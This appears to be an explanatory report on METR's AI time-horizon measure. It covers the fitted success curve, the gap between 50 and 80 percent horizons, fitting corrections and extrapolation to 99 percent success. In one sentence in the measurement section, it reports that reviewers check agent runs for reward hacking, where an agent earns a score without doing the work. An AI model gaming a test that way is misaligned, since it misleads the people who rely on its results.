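# Reliability thresholds in AI time-horizon estimates and the success rates that paid work requires

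## What a time horizon is and why it needs a stated success rate

The time horizon of an AI agent is the length of task that the agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by the working time a skilled person needs for the same task. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task in many steps on its own. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since published horizons for many of the leading models.

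An AI agent's time horizon depends on the success rate required. When METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, its horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50 percent success rate and 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to figures from METR's report that the forum user tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform*. Someone who needed four good results in five, rather than one in two, had to give the agent tasks of under half an hour instead of a couple of hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found a similar gap in other models, with 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. Horizons have since grown, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts newer models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week.

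A time horizon is defined only for a given success rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, start from a distribution of tasks and write p(t) for the probability that an agent succeeds on a task from it with human time t. They assume that p(t) always falls as t grows, so only one task length corresponds to any given success rate q, and that length is the agent's q-horizon. The same agent may have a different q-horizon on a different distribution of tasks.

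### How METR measures it

Human time was chosen as the scale because of how agents fail. METR's announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), argues that agents struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step. If so, agents should fail more often at tasks that take people longer, and they do. Kwa and colleagues regressed their models' average success rate on the logarithm of human time and got an R² of about 0.8, so length accounts for roughly four fifths of the variation in success between tasks. The scale also allows very unequal models to be compared. GPT-2, from 2019, has a 50 percent horizon of two seconds, while o3, from 2025, has one of 110 minutes.

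The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97, nearly all from a collection called HCAST, take a person between one minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench, each of which counts as eight hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-card code that makes a trading program about 30 times faster. Software scores every answer.

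To measure how long the tasks take people, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. This leaves out failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. The researchers had no usable timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated the length of those themselves.

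These task lengths are only rough measurements. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calculated that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined how that uncertainty affects the horizons. Taking the failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, which is how long the best horizon takes to double, moved by less than 10 percent in every variant. The trend is therefore more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves, which makes it difficult to compare a horizon with the length of an actual job.

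The agent then attempts every task several times. The original study used about eight runs per task, and the current procedure, described on METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses six. Each run ends as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which an agent earns the score without doing the work, and rescore the runs where they find it.

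### The success curve

From the passes and fails METR estimates a success curve, the agent's probability of success S(t) on a task with human time t:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t, with two parameters. The first, h, is the 50 percent horizon, because S = 1/(1 + 1) when t = h. The second, β, is the slope, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, S/(1 − S), equal (h/t)^β, so doubling the length of a task halves the odds if β is 1 and reduces them further if β is larger.

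GPT-5's two published horizons determine its curve. The 50 percent horizon gives h = 137 minutes, and the 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes gives a β of about 0.81. The formula predicts success on about 94 percent of attempts at five-minute tasks and about 27 percent at eight-hour tasks. An agent with the same h but a β of 2 would have an 80 percent horizon of just under 70 minutes. Two agents with the same 50 percent horizon can therefore differ almost threefold in the length of task they complete 80 percent of the time.

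METR fits h and β separately for each agent, choosing the values that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size to keep large families from dominating the fit. A family of 16 therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve gives an 80 percent chance of success.

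Kwa and colleagues say the formula fits the data fairly well, though success drops abruptly between tasks that take under a minute and longer ones. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. They found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is then a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version predicted held-out results better than the standard formula.

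### The task suites

METR has changed its tasks as models have improved. The original suite, Time Horizon 1.0, had 170 tasks. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the lengths of the rest. Switching to the new suite alone raised GPT-5's 50 percent horizon by 55 percent, to 214 minutes, and lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent. The new values mostly stayed within the old margins of error, partly because those margins were wide.

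By May 2026 this suite was also running short of hard tasks, and METR marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results on a harder set, the TH2 tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the additions include more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times. In the same update, METR tested models on work that calls for judgement, and they did worse. The models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Horizons from different suites are not directly comparable, so a quoted figure should come with the name of its suite as well as its success rate.

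### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes a person, though people often think it means that an agent can run unattended for two hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but it does not publish exact agent times because they vary so much between computing providers. Combining small, independent tasks does not make a longer one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

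The measure also covers a narrow range of work. Most tasks in the first two suites come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar growth in other fields but different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The tasks have complete instructions and answers that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. The people METR timed had little prior context, so a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes chief executives who had changed strategy because they thought AI might replace whole departments, and points out that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace.

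A 50 percent success rate is an average over tasks as well as over attempts, so it doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why 50 percent, and why an employer may need another rate

METR took its method from psychometrics, the statistics of testing people, where a standard way to express ability is the difficulty at which someone has an even chance of success. The data also determine the middle of the curve best, because the curve is steepest there and a small error in the success rate barely changes the task length. On GPT-5's curve, the task length at which success falls to 49 percent is only 5 percent longer than the length at 50 percent. The difference is 8 percent between 80 and 79 percent success, but the length more than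 doubles between 99 and 98 percent. A handful of broken tasks could cause an error of that size, and METR gives this sensitivity as one reason for not publishing a 99 percent horizon. Estimating that horizon would also require many more tasks, most of them very short.

The 50 percent horizon's advantage in stability shrinks once a model becomes too capable for its test suite. In a March 2026 note, METR refitted the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest 50 percent horizon, using a range of reasonable curves. The 50 percent horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80 percent horizon by a factor of 2. The 50 percent horizon was only slightly steadier because the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve.

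None of these reasons concerns what a buyer of work needs. A contributor to *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a page on AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, drew on experience with teams that use these tools. The contributor wrote that an agent that succeeds half the time can be enormously useful if a person checks each result before it goes out and discards the failures. If results go straight to customers, the same agent is a disaster, and the contributor put the success rate needed somewhere between 95 and 99.9 percent. That range is one practitioner's judgement, but the reasoning is sound. The rate needed depends on who catches the failures and how much harm the uncaught ones do, and METR's tests measure neither.

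Using a published horizon to make a judgement about paid work therefore takes several steps. The first is to read the 80 percent horizon from the fitted curve, and the second is to extend the estimate to 90, 99 and 99.9 percent, where there is little data. The next two are to check whether an agent fails the same tasks every time and whether success on benchmark tasks carries over to real work. An employer can then calculate the success rate that a particular task requires from the cost of review, the cost of errors and the standard that people reach in the same job. The last step is to use the growth of horizons over time to forecast when agents will reach that rate.

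## Reading the 80 percent horizon from the fitted curve

METR reads the 80 percent horizon from the same success curve as the 50 percent horizon. Setting S(t) to 0.8 in the formula for the curve gives (t/h)^β = 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4. Since h is the 50 percent horizon, the ratio of the two horizons is

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = 4^{-1/\beta}$$

The ratio of the 80 percent horizon to the 50 percent horizon depends only on the slope β. The 80 percent horizon is half the 50 percent horizon when the slope is 2, a quarter when it is 1, and a sixteenth when it is 0.5. If the 50 percent horizon is R times the 80 percent horizon, the slope is ln 4 / ln R, so the gap of four to six times in METR's original paper corresponds to slopes between about 1.0 and 0.77.

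Small errors in the slope matter more when the curve is shallow. Lowering β from 1.0 to 0.9 widens the gap between the two horizons from a factor of 4 to 4.7, but lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 widens the gap from a factor of 10 to 16. The most capable model with both horizons given below has a slope of about 0.6.

### Measured horizons

The table gives both horizons for some leading models. The figures for o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 are METR's, as relayed by forum users in *tdko's Shortform*. The Opus 4.6 interval comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff. The Opus 4.5 interval comes from a comment under shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025). The last two columns are calculated from the formula.

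| Model and release | Suite | 50 percent horizon (95 percent interval) | 80 percent horizon | Gap | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 1.1, before correction | 4 min | 29 s | 8 times | 0.65 |
| o3, April 2025 | 1.0 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 times | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 1.0 | about 1 h 20 min | 20 min | 4 times | 1.0 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.0 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 times | 0.81 |
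| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 1.0 at 50 percent, 1.1 at 80 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) | 42 min | about 7 times | about 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 1.1, before correction | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 14 times | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 1.1, corrected | 11 h 59 min (5.3 to 66 h) | about 1 h 10 min | 10 times | 0.60 |

The newest figure, Faisal's working week for GPT-6 Astra, comes with no interval and no 80 percent horizon, so it gives no ratio.

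The table is weak evidence that the gap widened from about five times in mid-2025 to about ten times for Opus 4.6. A widening gap would matter to employers because it would mean that agents were getting better at long tasks much faster than they were becoming reliable at short ones. Even if the 80 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 were exactly 70 minutes, the interval for its 50 percent horizon would allow a gap anywhere from 4.5 to 57 times. The 2025 models also ran on a different suite, and METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models when it introduced Time Horizon 1.1. Claude 3 Opus, one of the re-estimated models, already had a gap of about eight times in 2024, although a fitting mistake that METR later corrected probably exaggerated it.

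People were already arguing about this when METR measured Opus 4.5. One participant in the forum discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* compared METR's results with a lower 50 percent horizon and a slightly higher 80 percent horizon. The lower 50 percent value was around the 15th to 20th percentile of METR's range, and the higher 80 percent value was around the 60th. Chance could explain a difference of that size, so the participant thought the evidence of a widening gap between the two horizons was weak.

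### The fitting mistake

Part of the gap came from METR's software. Until March 3, 2026, the program that fitted the curves scored each pair of values for h and β by how likely they made the observed results, then subtracted a penalty equal to β², which favoured shallow curves. Such penalties, known as regularization, are a standard way to stop a model from fitting noise, but this one pulled every slope towards zero for no good reason.

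In a March 2026 note for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry reported that the penalty lowered 80 percent horizons across all models. It also tended to lower the 50 percent horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. METR fixed the mistake by giving the data 10,000 times more weight relative to the penalty, which leaves the penalty with no practical effect. The fix lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. For Opus 4.6, it reduced the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons from a factor of 14 to about 10.

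### How short and long tasks affect the 80 percent horizon

The corrected curve still has only two parameters, so it cannot fit short and long tasks separately. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) pointed out that better results on tasks at an agent's 20 percent horizon can lower its 80 percent horizon. METR also said the 80 percent figure began as something of an afterthought, meant as a robustness check.

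For example, suppose that a suite has equal numbers of tasks lasting 30 minutes, 2 hours and 8 hours, and that an agent succeeds on 80, 50 and 20 percent of them, respectively. A curve with a slope of 1 fits these results exactly, with a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 30 minutes. A new version of the agent then succeeds on 40 percent of the 8-hour tasks and does as well as before on the others. The slope of the best-fitting curve drops to about 0.62. The 50 percent horizon rises to 3 hours 15 minutes, but the 80 percent horizon falls to 21 minutes, even though the agent does no worse at any task length. The ratio between the two horizons grows from 4 to about 9.

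Failures on very short tasks have a similar effect. The fitting method penalizes the curve for each result by the negative logarithm of the probability that the curve gave it, so a failure where the curve predicted 99.9 percent success counts ten times as much as one where it predicted 50 percent. These large penalties produce a shallower curve that predicts more failures on easy tasks, which lowers the 80 percent horizon and tends to raise the 50 percent one.

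Barry tested how much this matters for Opus 4.6 by changing its results to show it passing every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. The 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, but the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Changing results only on tasks far shorter than either horizon therefore cut the ratio between the two from about ten to less than five.

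At the other end of the curve, the suite had too few long tasks to constrain the fit for Opus 4.6. When Barry removed the tasks whose instructions and solutions are public, about 15 percent of the suite, the model's 50 percent horizon fell by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from the RE-Bench research problems. For example, Opus 4.6 solved one of them on every attempt, while Opus 4.5 had never solved it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thought the high scores were legitimate. The drop mainly shows how much the estimate depends on a few long tasks.

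### Errors in the human times

The horizons also depend on human times that METR knows only roughly. If every recorded time were twice the true one, both horizons would double, but the slope and the ratio between the horizons would stay the same. The error in ErnestScribbler's analysis that could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 is of this kind, so it makes both horizons less certain but has little effect on their ratio. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 percent. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones, and the slope would be wrong too.

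Random errors in the recorded task times, by contrast, flatten the curve. A three-hour task that METR recorded as taking 30 minutes adds failures to the short end, and a short task recorded as a long one adds successes to the long end. The first kind of error affects the 80 percent horizon more, so random errors generally make it too low. They also tend to make the 50 percent horizon too high for models whose horizon is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates.

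Barry estimated the size of this effect with SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It adds random errors to the task lengths, refits the curve many times and records how the horizons change as the errors grow. It then extends that relationship backwards to estimate the horizons without any error. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates to error levels for which no data exist. For Opus 4.6, adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the 50 percent horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

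Barry also replaced METR's curve with several others. One version gave every model the same slope. Another multiplied the predicted success rate by 0.995, so that the agent had some chance of failing even a trivial task. A third used a Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how long parts last. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6 before and after the adjustment for noise. Apart from the standard 50 percent horizon, the unadjusted values are calculated from the percentage changes in Barry's note.

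| Curve | 50 and 80 percent horizons, unadjusted | Gap | 50 and 80 percent horizons, adjusted for noise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 11 h 59 min, 1 h 10 min | 10.3 times | 7 h 38 min, 1 h 16 min | 6.0 times |
| Maximum success of 99.5 percent | 11 h 10 min, 1 h 17 min | 8.8 times | 7 h 4 min, 1 h 25 min | 5.0 times |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min, 1 h 8 min | 9.9 times | 6 h 49 min, 1 h 14 min | 5.5 times |
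| Same slope for every model | 8 h 20 min, 1 h 36 min | 5.2 times | 7 h 51 min, 1 h 30 min | 5.2 times |

After the noise adjustment, all four methods give a gap of five to six times, about the same as in METR's original paper. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the adjustment would also shrink the older models' gaps. Barry suggested that 80 percent horizons in general should perhaps be about 20 percent higher, which would lower GPT-5's gap from 5.5 times to about 4.6. Some widening may therefore remain, but most of the apparent doubling since mid-2025 disappears under reasonable changes to the method. The measurements are too imprecise to show whether the rest is real.

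### One slope for every model

The shared slope matters more than the other alternatives because it makes the gap the same for every model. If agents differed in how steeply their success rates fall as tasks get longer, separate slopes should predict their results better. Barry tested this by removing one family of tasks at a time, refitting the curves and predicting the missing results. The shared slope gave the best predictions of all the methods. With only about 230 tasks, estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

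Nguyen and Fithian reached the same conclusion with a larger set of tests on 228 tasks and 26 models. They compared methods on 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and the shared slope did better than METR's standard method on 11. Three of the measures directly score a method's predicted 80 percent horizon. Each gives a penalty of 0.8 points for every failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 points for every success on a longer one. The expected penalty is lowest when the horizon separates tasks with more than an 80 percent chance of success from those with less.

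They then developed two improved versions of the shared slope. Both use a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, to convert human time into difficulty for AI. The second also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, treats tasks in the same family as more alike, and allows for repeated attempts at a task tending to have the same outcome. Both did better than the plain shared slope on all 12 measures, including those for the 80 percent horizon, though for most individual models the difference was too small to be sure of.

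The improvement came mostly from models with 50 percent horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks get longer without getting much harder for AI, so success rates barely change and a horizon in that range is difficult to locate. For the strongest models, whose 50 percent horizons are well above 30 minutes, the new curves nearly matched the simpler one, so they give little reason to revise the horizons of recent models.

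### Typical tasks and average success

Most of the corrections so far raise the 80 percent horizon. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's figures are about ten times too high. Moss used a Bayesian version of a model that exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. In this model, each task has its own difficulty, which on average rises with the time humans need but can be well above or below the average for tasks of that length. Moss found that a sizeable share of tasks were as hard for AI as tasks 22 times as long.

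When tasks of the same length differ this much in difficulty, "80 percent success" can mean that the agent has an 80 percent chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length. It can also mean that the agent succeeds on 80 percent of attempts across all tasks of that length, which Moss called the marginal success rate.

Suppose that one-hour tasks come in three equally common types: easy, typical and hard. The agent's odds of success are 4 to 1 on a typical task (80 percent), 20 times better on an easy one (about 99 percent) and 20 times worse on a hard one (about 17 percent). The average success rate is only 65 percent. The hard tasks lower it by much more than the easy ones raise it, because an 80 percent success rate leaves little room for improvement. If the slope for each type is 1, the average reaches 80 percent only when tasks are shortened to 14 minutes. The agent's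 80 percent horizon is therefore one hour for typical tasks but 14 minutes for tasks in general. At 50 percent the two horizons are equal, because the easy tasks raise the average as much as the hard ones lower it.

An employer who cannot tell in advance which tasks will be hard for an agent needs to know its average success rate over all of them. Using that average, Moss estimated the 80 percent horizon of the leading models at roughly 6 minutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, METR had reported an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes. Moss calculated 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for the average over tasks.

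Moss assumed that METR's figure described a typical task. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original paper, replied in the comments that it described something closer to the average over tasks. METR fits its curve to every attempt, including those at unusually hard tasks, and does not work out which tasks are typical for their length. The hard tasks have therefore already made the curve flatter and the 80 percent horizon shorter. Moss accepted that "typical" was wrong, but doubted that METR's method gave the average either, since it does not explicitly average over tasks of different difficulty.

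Barry agreed with Moss that the average was the right definition, but had built a separate Bayesian model that produced 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's. The disagreement probably came from the tasks that no one had timed successfully. Moss treated all human times as exact, so errors in the estimated lengths made tasks seem to vary more in difficulty than they did. Barry handled the timed and untimed tasks separately and used only the timed ones to calculate horizons. Moss found this explanation plausible and said that the 80 percent horizon depended heavily on the model's assumptions.

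Later results favour Kwa and Barry. One method in Barry's March note smooths the observed success rates of tasks of similar length, without assuming a particular curve or estimating difficulty. Because it includes both easy and hard tasks, it comes close to measuring the average directly. It puts the 80 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 1 hour 7 minutes. If the average success rate had fallen to 80 percent at around 6 minutes, this method should have shown it. Nguyen and Fithian's second model explicitly averages over tasks of different difficulty, as Moss wanted, and for the strongest models it still gave nearly the same curve as the simple shared slope. METR's 80 percent horizons could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but a tenfold error looks unlikely on METR's own tasks.

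### What to report with an 80 percent horizon

An 80 percent horizon is easiest to interpret alongside the 50 percent horizon from the same suite and the same version of the analysis. For Opus 4.6, the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon was 14 before March 3, 2026 and 10 after it, though the model had not changed. Both horizons need uncertainty intervals, and so does the ratio if someone claims it has changed. An error in the slope affects the two horizons differently, so the interval for one of them gives little information about the ratio.

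The slope should be reported with the base of the logarithm used for task length. Nguyen and Fithian measure task length in doublings, so their slope is the fall in the log-odds of success each time a task doubles in length. GPT-5's slope of 0.81 would be 0.56 on that scale. Putting 0.56 into the formula for the ratio would give 12 instead of 5.5.

The most useful addition is the observed success rate at each task length. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting the chance of success at fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against model release dates. Their plot uses fitted values, but METR publishes its raw results, so anyone can calculate the observed rates. Even fitted success rates at fixed lengths depend less on the choice of curve than the horizon does. For Opus 4.6, the standard curve and the shared-slope curve give 50 percent horizons more than three and a half hours apart. But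 the standard curve gives success rates of 81 percent on one-hour tasks and 56 percent on eight-hour tasks, while the shared-slope curve gives 86 and 51 percent.

Observed success rates should be reported with the number of tasks they are based on. The original suite had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours. If an agent always solves some of them and never solves the rest, an observed success rate of 80 percent has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Running the agent more times on the same 14 tasks would barely reduce that error.

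## Estimating horizons at 90, 99 and 99.9 percent

METR publishes horizons only at 50 and 80 percent, so anyone who needs a 99 percent horizon has to extrapolate. Measuring one directly is hard mainly because it takes so many tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 99 percent completes n independent tasks without a failure with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at n = 299. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an agent's success rate is above 99 percent therefore takes at least 299 tasks if none fail, or 473 if one does. For any other rate p, the number of tasks needed with no failures is about 3/(1 − p), or roughly 30 for 90 percent and 3,000 for 99.9 percent.

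METR's task suites are too small to estimate horizons at 99 or 99.9 percent. If an agent passed all 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, that would show with 95 percent confidence only that its success rate was at least 98.7 percent, and this figure combines tasks of every length. Repeating tasks adds no evidence if the agent always gets the same result on a given task. In that case, six attempts at each of 50 tasks count as only 50 attempts, and 50 successes support a rate of at least 94 percent.

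The tasks would also have to be very short, and METR considers such tasks harder to design and to time reliably. If one task in a hundred is broken, even a perfect agent scores 99 percent, and no number of attempts will show whether an agent's real rate is 99 or 99.9 percent. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50 and 80 percent horizons, but that growth rate can't be used to work out how long a 99 percent horizon is today.

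### Three ways to extend the curve

Researchers have used three curves to extrapolate. All pass through the 50 percent horizon (t₅₀), but they differ in how fast success approaches 100 percent as tasks get shorter.

The simplest assumes a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent makes a fatal mistake in the next unit of a task, given that it has made none so far, with the units measured in human time. If it never changes, success falls by the same proportion with every added minute, and the horizon at success rate p is

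$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,t/t_{50}}, \qquad \frac{t_p}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The Weibull curve adds a shape parameter κ, which lets the hazard rate change as the task goes on:

$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,(t/t_{50})^{\kappa}}, \qquad \frac{t_p}{t_{50}} = \left(\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/\kappa}$$

The hazard rate is again constant when κ is 1, falls over the course of a task when κ is below 1, and rises when κ is above 1.

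The third is METR's own success curve, which statisticians call log-logistic. For any success rate p, its slope β gives

$$\frac{t_p}{t_{50}} = \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table applies these formulas to an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours. The κ values cover the range that one analysis found for leading models, and a β of 0.6 matches the corrected curve of Claude Opus 4.6.

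| Curve | 80 percent | 90 percent | 99 percent | 99.9 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min | 8 min 42 s | 52 s |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 2 h 50 min | 1 h 14 min | 5 min 26 s | 25 s |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1 h 31 min | 26 min | 31 s | 0.7 s |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 1 h 46 min | 38 min | 1 min 55 s | 6 s |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.6 | 1 h | 15 min | 17 s | 0.4 s |

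The longest and shortest estimates differ by a factor of about three at 80 percent, by 31 at 99 percent and by more than 140 at 99.9 percent. With a constant hazard rate, the 99 percent horizon is the 10-hour horizon divided by 69, while on a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 it is the 10-hour horizon divided by 312. Moving from 99 to 99.9 percent shortens the horizon by a further factor of 10 with a constant hazard rate, by 18 on that log-logistic curve and by about 47 on the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6.

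The value of κ or β matters more than the choice between the Weibull and log-logistic formulas. With both parameters set to 0.6, the 99 percent horizon is 31 seconds under the Weibull and 17 seconds under the log-logistic. Raising β from 0.6 to 0.8 lengthens the log-logistic horizon almost sevenfold, and estimates of β are far too imprecise to rule out a change of that size. GPT-5's published horizons on the original suite imply a β of 0.81 and a 99 percent horizon of about 29 seconds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's results from that suite and got a β of 1.11 for the same model, which implies a horizon of 1 minute 56 seconds.

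Barry's alternative curves for Opus 4.6 also roughly agreed at 80 percent, even before the adjustment for noise, but they diverge at higher thresholds. Extended to 99 percent, the unadjusted Weibull curve gives 8 seconds, the standard curve 19 seconds and the curve with a shared slope about 2 minutes. The version that caps success at 99.5 percent gives 12 seconds and has no 99.9 percent horizon, since no task is short enough for the agent to reach that rate. The other curves assume that success approaches 100 percent as task length approaches zero, which requires both that the agent is able to do very short tasks and that crashes, misread instructions and broken tasks almost never cause failures on them.

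Horizons this short also fall in the range of METR's single-step tasks, and the curve does not connect those tasks smoothly to the longer ones. A 19-second horizon extrapolated from multi-hour debugging tasks is little help in predicting how often the agent will pick the right file from a list.

### Ord's half-life and his change of mind

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a reason to expect a constant hazard rate. Suppose that a long task is a chain of subtasks, that the agent has to get every one right, and that its chance of failing each depends only on how long that subtask would take a person. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task, and the 50 percent horizon is the half-life. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. The predicted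 success rate is the same whether a job is described as one 60-minute task or six 10-minute ones.

The idea explained several of METR's findings with a single parameter. For example, if the hazard rate halves every seven months, horizons at every success rate double every seven months. This fits METR's finding that doubling times were nearly equal at 50 and 80 percent. The idea also implies that the 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50 percent one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the measured ratio was 0.25 (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He drew exponential curves over METR's plots and judged that they fitted about as well as the log-logistic ones, but left a formal comparison to others.

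Later measurements suggest that assuming a constant hazard rate overestimates horizons at high success rates. Under that assumption, every agent's 50 percent horizon is 3.1 times its 80 percent horizon. The ratios METR has published are all larger, and Barry's corrections for noise reduced the ratio for Opus 4.6 only to five or six. The top row of the table is therefore best read as an upper limit.

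The people METR timed did not fit a constant hazard rate either. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant rate would predict about 6 percent at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. He also gave another explanation, that the human results pool people of different ability and the strong ones account for most of the successes on long tasks. He noted in a footnote that pooling easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on an agent's curve.

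In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the half-life model. An analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded him. Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that the shape parameter κ was below 1 for every AI model. It was about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. κ had changed little as models improved, and their progress had come from a lower hazard rate throughout the task. Ord concluded that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on, so agents do better than a half-life predicts on tasks longer than their 50 percent horizon and worse on shorter ones.

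Taken literally, the human κ of 0.37 implies that someone with a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours has a 99 percent horizon of about 0.4 seconds. Nobody is that unreliable at tasks they know how to do. A curve fitted to tasks of minutes and hours, with people of mixed ability and some faulty tasks, probably doesn't predict success rates on tasks that take half a second.

According to Ord, the log-logistic curve fitted Hamilton's data slightly better than the Weibull and gave a 99 percent horizon 20 times longer. If the two curves agreed at both 50 and 80 percent, their 99 percent horizons couldn't differ by that much. For example, if the 50 percent horizon were four times the 80 percent one, the 99 percent horizons would differ by a factor of only 1.8. Most of the twentyfold gap must therefore come from differences between the curves at lower success rates. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull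 because he found it more plausible in advance, but he called 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain".

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a forum post replying to Ord, also argues for the log-logistic curve, but without using hazard rates. It treats the time a human needs for a task as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess opponent. In the Bradley–Terry model, a player's chance of winning is their own score divided by the sum of both players' scores. If the agent's score is t₅₀ and the task's score is t, this formula gives METR's curve with a slope of 1. On this view, longer tasks are stronger opponents, and the risk of failure doesn't need to accumulate as the agent works.

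### Why a horizon curve cannot show how the hazard changes

Ord's footnote turned out to matter more than the half-life. Zhao proved that a horizon curve cannot show whether the hazard rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve as a falling rate would.

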